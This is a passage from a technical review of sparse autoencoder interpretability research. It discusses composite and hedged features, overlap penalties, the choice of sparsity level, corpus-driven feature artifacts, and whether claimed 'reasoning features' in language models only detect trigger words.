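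The meta-features were similar to ordinary features in SAEs of about the same width. When the researchers replaced each meta-feature's direction with its nearest match from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. So sums of features from a narrow dictionary can approximate the features of a wide one fairly well.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE width gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features, and that researchers should choose the width to suit the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all, and they note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

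Their task results give some support to this advice. The effect of width on how well the best single feature detected a concept varied by dataset. In another test, they ablated the features most relevant to one class and checked whether probes for the other classes still worked. Wider SAEs generally did worse. Composite features could cause this, since ablating a "blue square" feature also damages the probe for squares. But the test ablated at most 50 features, so wide SAEs might also have done worse because splitting had spread the class over more features than that.

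### Does a feature with parts count as several concepts?

The evidence against atomicity is weaker than the evidence against completeness. An input that activates "blue square" contains something blue and something square, but a text that mentions Einstein need not be about Germany or electricity, and Ireland is not a component of rugby in any ordinary sense. The model may place related concepts near one another because similar words tend to follow them. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the positions of feature directions carry rich structure that even a perfect list of monosemantic features would not explain. If so, a meta-SAE would find shared components even among atomic features.

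We also can't tell from the geometry how the model uses a direction. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which explain the statistical structure of the data, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations.

A small example shows how the two can differ. Let $b$ and $s$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "blue" and "square", and suppose two models both store a blue square as $b + s$. A later neuron in one model computes

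$$\mathrm{ReLU}(b \cdot x + s \cdot x - 1)$$

Suppose two models have identical activations $x$, with direction $b$ for "blue" and $s$ for "square". The first model has a neuron that outputs 1 for blue squares and 0 if either concept is missing. The second has one neuron that computes $b \cdot x$ and another that computes $s \cdot x$. "Blue square" is a unit of computation only in the first model, but an SAE trained on the activations would be the same for both, and so would its meta-SAE. The discussion under *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* similarly notes that even when data factor neatly into independent parts, the model may not treat those parts separately. The activations alone also can't show that "blue" and "square" are the correct features, because the first model computes with "blue square".

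As in the test that Chanin and colleagues ran on "short", a researcher could subtract the Einstein feature but keep its "German" component, then check whether the model still predicts Einstein's nationality. If it does, the model probably reads that component separately. The evidence from Leask and colleagues consists of directions and descriptions and includes no such test.

The meta-SAE's width and sparsity are also chosen by the researcher. With 49,152 meta-features, it could give each original direction its own meta-feature, and every feature would look atomic. With 2,304, it has to reuse meta-features across directions. The number of parts a feature splits into therefore depends on the meta-SAE's width, and Leask and colleagues found the same kind of dependence in ordinary SAEs. Meta-features can also be composites, because combining two parts that often occur together requires fewer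 active meta-features.

Training on directions instead of text adds a bias, because each direction counts once, however often its feature fires. A concept split into a hundred features therefore has a hundred times as much influence on the meta-SAE as a concept with a single feature, even if both are equally common in text.

Meta-SAEs show that features in a wide dictionary share components that resemble the features of narrower dictionaries. They do not show that these components are more basic to the model. The results are compatible with the fixed set of features that Peng and colleagues propose, because a dictionary can keep most of its features as it widens while gaining some that can be broken into components.

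### Pushing directions apart

If composite features overlap with their parts, a penalty on overlap should discourage them. "Blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with "blue" and 0.5 with "blue circle", while "blue" and "square" are perpendicular. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, add such a penalty to a BatchTopK SAE. Comparing all pairs among 65,536 features would be too expensive, so at each step they divide the features at random into groups of 8,192. For each group $C$, they compute

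$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \Big(\max_{j \in C,\, j \neq i} \cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

The method finds each feature's nearest neighbour within its group, squares the cosine similarity between the two, and averages the results for the group. The penalty is the average over all groups. Because the groups change at every step, similar features eventually end up in the same group.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their main experiments on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and repeated them on layer 20 of the same model and of Llama-3-8B. These are the layer 20 results with 70 active features:

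| Model and measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: explained variance | 84.3% | 81.1% | 83.6% |
| Gemma: composition rate | 0.490 | 0.349 | 0.340 |
| Gemma: absorption rate | 0.220 | 0.015 | 0.095 |
| Llama: explained variance | 76.9% | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| Llama: composition rate | 0.461 | 0.323 | 0.316 |
| Llama: absorption rate | 0.148 | 0.022 | 0.070 |

OrtSAE loses less than one percentage point of explained variance and takes 4% to 11% longer to train than BatchTopK, depending on the version. Matryoshka SAEs took 15% longer in the same comparison.

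The penalty would probably lower the composition rate even if the features matched concepts no better than before. This rate is the share of variance that a meta-SAE explains, so it measures how much structure the decoder directions share, and the penalty pushes those directions apart. The lower absorption rate is better evidence of improvement because it comes from a test with labelled concepts. OrtSAE also did somewhat better than BatchTopK at removing unwanted associations from a classifier, such as gender from a classifier of professions. But its features were no easier to describe, and they detected labelled concepts about as well as BatchTopK's.

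Korznikov and colleagues also decomposed individual BatchTopK features into OrtSAE features. A feature that fires only on "Queen" became approximately the sum of a "Queen" feature and a feature for titles and royalty. A "jaw" feature became a sum of features for "jaw", the mouth and the token "aw". At least in the first case, the word already implies the general concept, so the example is closer to absorption than to a combination of independent concepts such as "blue square".

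The penalty misses some composites. If "blue" and "square" always occur together, the SAE can store them in one feature with no close neighbours, so its penalty is low. The penalty can also separate directions that are close in the model, such as neighbouring days on the weekday circle. We cannot tell from a low cosine between features which of these happened.

### Training against a meta-SAE

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, penalises a feature if a meta-SAE can reconstruct its direction, even when no single neighbour is especially close. The main SAE and the meta-SAE take turns training, with ten steps for the first and then five for the second. If $\hat d_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of direction $d_i$, the main SAE's penalty is proportional to the average of

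$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat d_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and falls towards 0 as the reconstruction gets worse, at a rate set by $\sigma$. The main SAE lowers the penalty by moving its directions away from their current reconstructions, and the meta-SAE then adapts to the new directions.

On layer 20 of GPT-2 large, Levinson used 20,480 features with 64 active and 1,800 meta-features. The chosen setting reduced co-occurrence, measured by the average size of the correlation between two features' firing, by 7.5%. Automated interpretation scores rose from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but reconstruction error increased by 9.3%. Inserting the SAE's reconstructions into the language model raised the model's loss by 2.5% for the ordinary SAE and 3.1% for the jointly trained one.

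How much the joint SAE reduces co-occurrence depends heavily on the baseline. Levinson compared it with one ordinary SAE, whose average correlation was 0.00227. Four other SAEs trained without the penalty averaged 0.00215, which is 5% lower, and the joint SAE's average is only about 2% below theirs. Levinson cites the four runs as evidence that results vary little between runs, but that makes the first SAE's higher average harder to explain. The strongest penalty increased co-occurrence by roughly 3% to 4% and raised the reconstruction error by 13% to 20%.

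Co-occurrence is an indirect measure of composite features, and a lower average correlation need not mean fewer composites. In the colour and shape example, the average size of the correlation is 0.053 among the 20 separate features and 0.010 among the 100 composite ones. Levinson compared dictionaries of equal width, where the result would also depend on what the other 80 features do. The interpretation scores are more independent evidence, but they improved only slightly, with 51.6% of matched features scoring higher after joint training.

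Levinson's examples mostly concern words with several meanings. The ordinary SAE had one feature for "too", while the joint SAE had separate features for "too hot" and "me too". In Gemma 2 9B, where training had not fully converged, a feature for "cookies" separated into baked goods and browser cookies. These distinctions are useful, but the change looks more like feature splitting. The original features were not composites in the blue-square sense, because an ordinary use of "too" has only one of the two meanings. The change also did not always produce clearer features. The original "too" feature scored 0.727, and its two successors scored 0.681 and 0.174.

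### Changing the model to fit the features

Less overlap could still help with editing a model, whether or not it makes features more atomic. If a researcher adds $\delta$ times the direction $d_j$, a readout along another direction $d_k$ changes by $\delta\, d_j \cdot d_k$. This interference is zero when the directions are perpendicular. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, trained an SAE with an overlap penalty and inserted it after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. They froze its decoder and fine-tuned the language model around it on mathematical problems. Stronger penalties did not significantly reduce accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

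In one example, the model has to calculate how many pages of letters a man called Mike writes to friends in a year. Miller and colleagues replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model wrote about Aquaman instead but still reached the correct answer, 624. They report that, in tests with 12 features for first names, such swaps were more isolated when the penalties were stronger. This suggests that a language model can work with nearly perpendicular features. But fine-tuning changed the model to suit the SAE, so the result is not evidence that the original model used those features as its units.

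## Features that blend concepts when the dictionary or the sparsity setting is wrong

Narrow dictionaries also mix concepts, but for a different reason than wide ones with composite features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied SAEs with fewer features than there are concepts. They found that a concept without its own feature gets mixed into the features of correlated concepts, which they call feature hedging. Unlike absorption, which the sparsity penalty causes, hedging results from the reconstruction error, because representing two concepts roughly can produce a smaller squared error than representing one exactly and missing the other.

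### One feature for a parent and a child

This example uses the parent, "starts with S", and the child, "short", from the absorption example, but the SAE has room for only one feature. As before, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, both concepts have strength 1, and an input contains only the parent with probability $p_{10}$ and both concepts with probability $p_{11}$. We assume that there is no penalty on activity and no offset, and that the feature always fires at the strength that reconstructs the input best. The following calculation is not in the paper.

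Let the feature's direction lie at an angle $\theta$ from the parent, so that $d = \cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$. The squared error is then $\sin^2\theta$ if only the parent is present and $1 - \sin 2\theta$ if both are. On average it is

$$E(\theta) = p_{10}\sin^2\theta + p_{11}(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

Setting the slope to zero gives the best angle:

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2p_{11}}{p_{10}}$$

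With $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, the best direction lies about 13 degrees from the parent, and the error falls from 0.050 to about 0.038. A small tilt always reduces the error if the two concepts ever occur together, because the first term grows with $\theta^2$ while the second falls in proportion to $\theta$. If the parent never occurs alone, the best angle is 45 degrees, which gives the combined feature for two concepts that always co-occur.

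Chanin and colleagues trained a single-feature SAE on data with these probabilities. The child's component was about a quarter of the parent's in both the encoder and the decoder, close to the calculated 0.24. A higher L1 penalty did not help. The child never occurs without the parent, so the blend doesn't make the feature fire on any additional inputs.

Such a feature is easy to mislabel. If its encoder has the same direction, it fires at 0.97 on other S words and at 1.20 on "short". Its strongest activations would all be on "short", so a reader of the top 20 passages would name the feature after "short", the concept that contributes least to it.

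### Concepts that are only correlated

Hedging does not require a hierarchy. Chanin and colleagues varied how often a second concept occurred with and without the first, again with a single feature:

| Relation | Second concept when first is present | Second concept when first is absent | Blend in the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | 20% | 0% | positive |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | positive at a low L1 penalty, none at a high one |
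| Independent | 20% | 20% | none |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | negative |

The derivation above cannot produce a negative blend because it leaves out the offset $b$ that the decoder adds to every reconstruction. Suppose the feature fires at a fixed strength whenever the first concept is present. On all other inputs, the reconstruction is just $b$, so the best $b$ contains the second concept at its average strength on those inputs. The feature then has to add the difference between the second concept's average strength when the first concept is present and when it is absent, which is the first percentage in the table minus the second. This difference has the right sign in every row. For independent concepts, $b$ should contain 0.2 of the second concept, as Chanin and colleagues observed.

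A strong enough L1 penalty removes a positive blend, because the blend can make the feature fire when the second concept occurs alone. The penalty has no effect on a negative blend, which adds no activations. Adding a second feature solved both correlated cases, even with a low penalty, but in the parent-child case it would lead to absorption instead.

### Hedging in language models

If existing features contain traces of a concept that has no feature of its own, adding a feature for that concept should remove the traces. Chanin and colleagues used this prediction to look for hedging in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, made two copies, added 64 new features to one, and trained both on another 250 million tokens. They then compared the old features' decoder directions in the two copies, measured how much they differed along the new features'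 directions, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions. They call the average the hedging degree. They used the decoder because absorption changes a parent feature's encoder but not its decoder direction.

The hedging degree was much higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 features or fewer, and it stayed above zero even in SAEs with 65,536. L0 and layer affected it less. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than L1 SAEs, perhaps because the L1 penalty discourages positive blends.

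Chanin and colleagues count any value above zero as hedging, but that threshold seems too low. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and both the new features and any changes to the old ones will probably follow the high-variance directions. The new features and the changes would then overlap more than random directions do, even without hedging. The decline with width is better evidence of hedging because the theory predicts it.

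In a case study, Chanin and colleagues added one feature to an SAE with 8,192 features, and it came to fire on CSS stylesheets in HTML code. The old feature that lost most of the new feature's direction was for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets. "Rel" also links other kinds of file, so the two features resemble a parent and child.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that hedging did not explain their results on Pythia-160M, but their measure could easily have missed it. They scored hedging as one minus the absolute cosine between a feature's encoder and decoder directions, and the median score was 0.014. In the single-feature example, both directions tilt by the same 13 degrees, so the score would be zero despite the hedging.

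### Balancing hedging against absorption

Widening an SAE reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption. Matryoshka SAEs face the same trade-off, because each inner dictionary is in effect a narrow SAE, so it is also prone to hedging. If the innermost dictionary contains the parent's feature but not the child's, the derivation above applies to it.

Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder, so the parent fires more strongly when the child is present, while absorption subtracts some of that direction. Chanin and colleagues therefore multiplied the loss of each nested dictionary by a weight $\beta_m$, hoping that the two effects would cancel.

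They first tried this with one parent and three equally frequent children, and a single feature in the inner dictionary. The parent's feature hedged when the inner loss had a very large weight and showed absorption when the weight was zero. At a weight of 0.25, the features matched the concepts almost perfectly. But the researchers had started training from the correct solution, so the experiment shows only that training stays near that solution and doesn't show that training would find it. When the children occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise left some hedging of the most frequent child and some absorption of the rarest.

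On Gemma-2-2B, they used five nested dictionaries with 128 to 32,768 features and gave each one a fixed fraction of the weight of the next larger one. A fraction of about 0.75, which gives the innermost dictionary about a third of the outermost one's weight, beat both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE at detecting concepts with few features. It was also better at removing one class without damaging others, and absorption stayed low. However, larger fractions worked better on a related test, which involved removing an unwanted association from a classifier, and the researchers could not explain why. Balancing looks useful, but a single set of weights cannot suit every pair of parent and child features.

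### When too few features may fire

A dictionary can have a feature for every concept and still mix concepts if too few features are allowed to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from five concepts with perpendicular directions, with an average of two concepts present per input. One concept was positively correlated with the other four, which were otherwise independent. A BatchTopK SAE with five features and an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. They then started an SAE from this correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from the solution, and the features for the other four concepts each gained a component of the first concept's direction. This component was negative when the concepts were negatively correlated.

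A larger test, with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, compared a trained SAE at an L0 of 5 with one built from the true directions. The mean squared error was 2.73 for the trained SAE and 4.88 for the correct one. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and at this L0 such a plot would make the wrong dictionary look better.

The reason is much the same as with one feature, since a feature that isn't allowed to fire can't help reconstruct the input. Suppose concepts $i$ and $j$ are present with strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, but only feature $i$ fires. Tilting feature $i$ towards concept $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ lowers the squared error on this input by about $2 m_i m_j \varepsilon$. On inputs where the tilt does harm, the error rises only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the correct dictionary is not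 even a local minimum if some inputs contain more concepts than the number of features allowed to fire.

The proof covers TopK SAEs without biases and always predicts a positive blend, even for independent concepts. But in the experiments, uncorrelated concepts did not blend, and anti-correlated ones blended negatively. The offset probably explains the difference, as it does for a single feature.

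Negative blends could be common, because most pairs of topics in a large body of text rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" feature that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Steering with it would push the model towards French poetry but also away from Harry Potter. They suspect that such mixtures help explain why steering with SAE features often disappoints, but they did not test this.

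Too high an L0 also causes mixing. The proofs do not cover this case, but the two-dimensional example with rotated directions suggests a reason. If each input contains one concept and TopK allows two active features, the rotated dictionary reconstructs everything perfectly and has the same loss as the correct one. In the 50-concept test, too high an L0 affected fewer features than too low an L0. Many features were still correct at an L0 of 18, while every feature was affected at 5. Starting too low also had lasting effects. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training recovered the true directions, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many wrong features when training ended.

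### Finding the right L0

Nobody knows how many concepts an average input to a language model contains. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose training SAEs at several L0 values and computing the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions. When many features contain a bit of the same concept, their directions are slightly more similar. Two features whose directions each have a cosine of 0.2 with a shared concept, but are otherwise perpendicular, have a cosine of $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ with each other, about twice the typical value for random directions in Gemma-2-2B. The L0 with the lowest average should therefore be close to the right one, and in the 50-concept test it was.

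On real models, the curve did not always have a clear minimum. It had one for SAEs with 32,768 features on Llama-3.2-1B, but on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B it rose sharply at low L0 and was nearly flat over a wide range above that. In both models, the sharp rise began below an L0 of about 200. Sparse probes also performed best at about that L0 on a set of over 100 classification tasks. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the researchers estimated the right L0 at about 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100.

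These figures conflict with the first-letter results on Gemma Scope, where single features detected letters best at an L0 of roughly 25 to 100. Part of the difference may come from the tests, because the layer 12 probes could combine 16 features and so score well even if no single feature matched the concept. The best L0 also depends on the dictionary's width. With 25 features for the 50 artificial concepts, the cleanest features appeared near an L0 of 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common concepts an input contained on average.

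A single L0 may also not suit every feature. On layer 12, some features seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some features and too low for others.

They recommend the cosine metric mainly for ruling out an L0 that is too low, alongside other tests where labelled data exist. A clear rise at low L0 does not prove hedging, because absorption also makes decoder directions more similar and is also more common at low L0. The metric would also be a poor guide for SAEs like OrtSAE, whose training directly penalises similar decoder directions.

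In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) let the number of active features vary by input. They argue that a fixed number adds noise on simple inputs and omits structure on complex ones. A small network predicts how many features to use for each activation vector, and a penalty applies when the average exceeds a budget. This should help when some inputs contain many more concepts than others. But the researcher sets the budget, and if it is too low, training still favors features that blend concepts.

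### When unrelated concepts activate a feature

A feature can also respond to unrelated concepts because their directions overlap with its own. Suppose a feature's encoder direction matches one concept exactly, the feature fires when the dot product exceeds 0.3, and an unrelated concept has a cosine of 0.2 with the encoder direction. At strength 1, the unrelated concept produces a dot product of 0.2 and the feature stays off. At strength 2, it produces 0.4, so the feature fires even though its own concept is absent.

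Many small overlaps can have the same effect. If 50 concepts with random directions are present at strength 1 in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, their dot products with the encoder direction typically sum to about 0.15 in magnitude, and the sum exceeds 0.3 on about 2% of inputs. For a concept that occurs on one input in a thousand, a threshold of 0.3 would therefore produce about 20 false activations for every correct one. A threshold of 0.6 would eliminate nearly all the false activations but also miss the concept when it is weakly present. Training can reduce the problem by turning the encoder away from the concepts that interfere most, but it cannot avoid them all if there are far more concepts than dimensions.

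Cosines alone therefore do not show how much two features interfere. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, multiply the cosine between two decoder directions by how often both features fire and by the average product of their activations when they do. Two features with a cosine of 0.5 that never fire together have an interference of zero. A pair with a cosine of 0.1 that fires together on a fifth of inputs, each at strength 1, has an interference of 0.02. By this measure, penalizing every overlap, as OrtSAE does, also penalizes some pairs that do not interfere. But the measure relies on feature activations, so it misses interference from a concept that has no feature.

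Overlap can also be part of how a model stores related concepts. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), small autoencoders compressed 12 concepts whose correlations formed a circular pattern. With very few dimensions, the autoencoders placed the concepts on a circle, so that overlaps between correlated concepts helped reconstruction. With 6 to 10 dimensions, they stored concepts in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to filter out interference. If language models also place correlated concepts close together, similar decoder directions may be correct, but the cosine metric for choosing L0 would count them as mixing.

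### Words with several senses

Direct measurements of mixed features in language models are rare. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) compares the most active units for different concepts. For four parts of speech, about 38% of the most active units in the base model were common to all four, compared with about 18% in an SAE with 16,000 features. The SAE separates the concepts better, but the 18% may include features that don't mix them. For example, a dense feature that tracks position in the text could be among the most active for every part of speech.

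Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested SAEs on words with several meanings, such as "space" in "outer space" and in "the space between his teeth". They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest. For each pair, they checked whether the same SAE feature was most active on the word in both sentences. Ideally, this happens only when the meanings match.

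For SAEs on GPT-2 small, accuracy rose with width but levelled off at about 64 times the model's dimension, or 49,152 features. Ordinary ReLU SAEs had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although the latter two were designed to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. Minegishi and colleagues take this as evidence that better reconstruction does not guarantee cleaner features. However, their TopK SAEs had 96 to 384 active features (the L0) in a model with 768 dimensions. If too high an L0 also mixes concepts, this setting may partly explain the ranking.

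Some of these metrics can be high even when an SAE doesn't distinguish a word's meanings. An SAE whose most active feature depended only on the word would label every pair as having the same meaning. Its accuracy would be 50%, but its F1 would be 0.67, because it would find all the matching pairs and be right half the time. An SAE with random activations almost always has different top features for the two uses of a word, so it scores nearly perfectly on pairs with different meanings. Accuracy is the safest of these metrics, since neither SAE would score above chance on it.

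A wrong answer can have causes other than a feature that mixes concepts. A feature for the word "space" in any sense responds to a single nameable concept but fails whenever the meanings differ, and a feature that has split by context can fail even when the meanings match. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active feature may not represent the word's meaning. They looked at which next tokens such features promote, and the results for "space" were convincing, with "flight" and "gravity" in one context and "Layout" and "occupied" in the other. But for "ball" in the sense of a formal dance, the top two were "oons" and "istics", which complete "balloons" and "ballistics".

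## Features that reflect the corpus rather than a concept

An SAE's features can reflect the text used to train it, and their names can reflect the passages researchers use to interpret them. If those passages come from a narrow source, researchers may name a feature after the source instead of the concept. If the training text repeats the same notices and templates many times, the SAE may learn features for them. Abstract concepts such as reasoning also tend to come with typical words, and researchers can mistake a feature that detects only these words for one that detects the concept. Looking at new passages is enough to correct a bad name, but it doesn't change what the SAE has learned.

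### A bracket mistaken for medicine

Suppose a feature fires on the brackets around reference numbers, equally strongly in every kind of text, but 95% of these brackets in the corpus used to name it are in medical papers. If the top 20 passages are effectively a random sample, all 20 are medical with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, in which case a researcher would probably name the feature "medicine". The researcher would need to read 59 passages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one exception, and one exception among 59 is easy to dismiss as noise.

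If a feature that fires on brackets is named "medical text", checking the name's precision on the same corpus would not reveal the mistake, because 95% of the feature's activations are in medical text. The name's recall would be poor, since most words in a medical paper are not brackets, but low recall is common even among features with sensible names.

The top passages are also a biased sample. If the feature fires slightly more strongly in medical papers, perhaps because they often put several references in one bracket, the top 20 could all be medical even if only half of the corpus's brackets came from medical papers. Reading further down the list would then correct the bias slowly, if at all.

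### One neuron, three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the first clear demonstration of this problem in a language model. For each sentence, they took one vector of 768 numbers from the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, and treated each number as a neuron. Their 624,712 sentences came from four corpora: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

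In the Quora data, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In the novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Each corpus alone would have suggested a clear but different name for the neuron.

To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences, and the annotators did not know which. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. The sample was small, with 25 neurons and 33 random directions, but the gap to random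 sentences is too wide to be chance. Because patterns were about as common for random directions as for neurons, a clear pattern in the top ten sentences is little evidence that a direction has any meaning in the model.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. The four corpora occupy separate regions, which a linear classifier can tell apart with high accuracy. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are often neighbours that share a topic. Annotators also varied in how many patterns they found, from about 0.5 per set to more than 1.5.

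Some directions did have a more general meaning. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Most of the trends were specific to a corpus. Only 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four corpora, though that is still far more than chance would produce.

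SAE features should be less prone to this illusion because they can stay off when their concept is absent, whereas every direction has ten top sentences in any corpus. But they do not always stay off. Dorrell describes a feature in the GPT-2 SAE that fires on islands and beaches in web pages, the kind of text the SAE was trained on, and inside nested indentation in code. This is probably because the SAE had little code to learn from and so lacks a proper feature for deep indentation. Consistent with this, Dorrell found that the SAE's reconstruction error on code contained whitespace-related structure that would have been useful to capture. This feature is a single example, and nobody seems to have measured how often SAE features change meaning in this way.

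### Repeated text in the training data

An SAE's loss counts every copy of a repeated text. Suppose a phrase from a cookie notice appears at one position in 10,000 in the training text, and a rare but interesting concept at one in 100,000. If both are equally strong where they appear, a feature for the phrase reduces the loss ten times as much. The phrase is also easier to represent. The same words in the same context produce nearly the same activation vector each time, so one feature can reconstruct it almost exactly.

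The resulting feature may be sparse, monosemantic and easy to name. It mainly misleads people who treat the list of features as an inventory of the model's important concepts, because whether it appears in the dictionary depends on how the corpus was collected. Templates can cause a more serious problem by tying concepts together. If every arithmetic problem in the training text begins with the same heading, the heading and the arithmetic always occur together, so training does not favor separate features for them. Training on a corpus with arithmetic in running prose could lead the SAE to separate them.

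Peng and colleagues measured how much an SAE's features depend on its training text. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five corpora: their full collection, its datasets built from Wikipedia, its other datasets, and two random groups of datasets. They compared each pair of corpora, counting features as matched if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched. PCA directions fitted to the same corpora matched at most 15% of the time, and typically about 1%, so similar data alone do not explain the overlap. Matching features by their activations instead of their directions gave a similar range, from 22% to 61%.

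A sizeable part of each dictionary therefore reappears when the corpus changes, and common features were more likely to reappear. But at least 41% of features had no match even in the most similar pair of dictionaries, and some pairs shared training data because the full collection included the splits. All the texts also came from datasets for training an embedding model, so the Wikipedia and non-Wikipedia parts probably differ less than web pages and code do.

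A feature that appears in several dictionaries trained on different corpora is unlikely to be an artifact of one corpus, but its label may still be wrong. Most English corpora contain the word "wait", so a feature for this word could appear in all of the dictionaries, even if someone has mislabelled it "reconsidering a step".

### Do reasoning features detect reasoning?

This kind of confusion is central to a dispute about models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2025) reported SAE features for uncertainty, exploration and reflection in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from the output of the larger model DeepSeek-R1.

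The researchers compared R1's reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that were much more frequent in the reasoning and that people use when thinking aloud, such as "maybe" and "wait". They then scored each feature with a metric called ReasonScore, which measures how strongly the feature's activity is concentrated around these words, from two tokens before to three after, and gives a bonus to features that respond to many of the ten. They inspected the 200 highest-scoring features and judged that 46 matched some aspect of reasoning. The examples that activate these features most strongly are full of "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively". Because the metric selected for features that are active around such words, these examples cannot show that the features represent anything beyond the words.

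The steering results are more independent evidence. Galichin and colleagues added each feature's direction at twice its maximum activation while the model worked on test problems. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the best of the seven features they report raised accuracy from 53.3% to 66.7%, which is only four more correct answers out of 30. On the larger MATH-500 set, the best feature raised accuracy from 93.2% to 95.4%. In a preliminary test of all 46 features on that set, nine improved accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 had little or no effect or lowered it slightly, and eight lowered it by up to four points.

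Galichin and colleagues also argue that the features exist only in models trained to reason. They started with an SAE trained on the original Llama model and ordinary chats, then changed the model, the training text or both. Of the 46 features, 51% to 60% were present after both changes, depending on which came first, but at most 4% were present after only one. This is some evidence that the features don't merely detect words such as "wait" and "alternatively", because almost none of them appeared when the original model was given reasoning text containing those words. But training a model to reason also changes what it predicts after "wait", which could shift the direction for that word enough to prevent a match.

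#### Inserting the trigger words

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to falsify claims that sparse autoencoders find reasoning features. To count as a reasoning feature, a feature had to fire on reasoning, even when the reasoning was reworded, and not fire on other text that used the same phrases. They tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, covering six models.

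In each configuration, they picked the 100 features that best distinguished written-out reasoning from general web text. They measured this with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. They took the tokens on which each feature fired most strongly and inserted a few of them into web text at the start, scattered throughout, in place of other words, as short phrases, or with the words that usually come before them. If a feature detects reasoning itself, these insertions should have little effect on its activation.

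Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded to the insertion, counting any significant effect with a $d$ of at least 0.2, which is a low threshold. In the 14 configurations that the paper tabulates in full, the share with a large effect ($d$ of at least 0.8) ranged from 23% to 66%. Still, the average effect of inserting a few tokens was often about as large as the difference between real reasoning and web text, which was between 0.68 and 1.04 for these features.

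Ma and colleagues also tested the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained. With mathematical reasoning as the reference, 77 of the 100 candidate features responded, 46 of them strongly. With reasoning on general topics, 59 responded, 25 of them strongly. But Ma and colleagues chose these candidates by Cohen's $d$, not ReasonScore, so these results do not directly apply to the 46 features in the original claim.

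A defender of reasoning features could object that reading "wait" may briefly prepare a model to reconsider something, even in a recipe, in which case the activation of a feature for reconsidering would be correct. The insertion test doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that a few tokens are enough to activate the feature, not what the model does with them.

#### Rewording the reasoning

Features that did not respond to insertion went on to a harder test. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, examined the texts that activated a feature most strongly, guessed what the feature detected, and wrote two kinds of text to show that the feature did not detect reasoning. The first kind matched the guess but contained no reasoning, and had to activate the feature to at least half of its maximum. The second kind paraphrased reasoning without removing it, and had to keep activation below 5% of the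 maximum. The model had up to ten rounds to find three texts of each kind.

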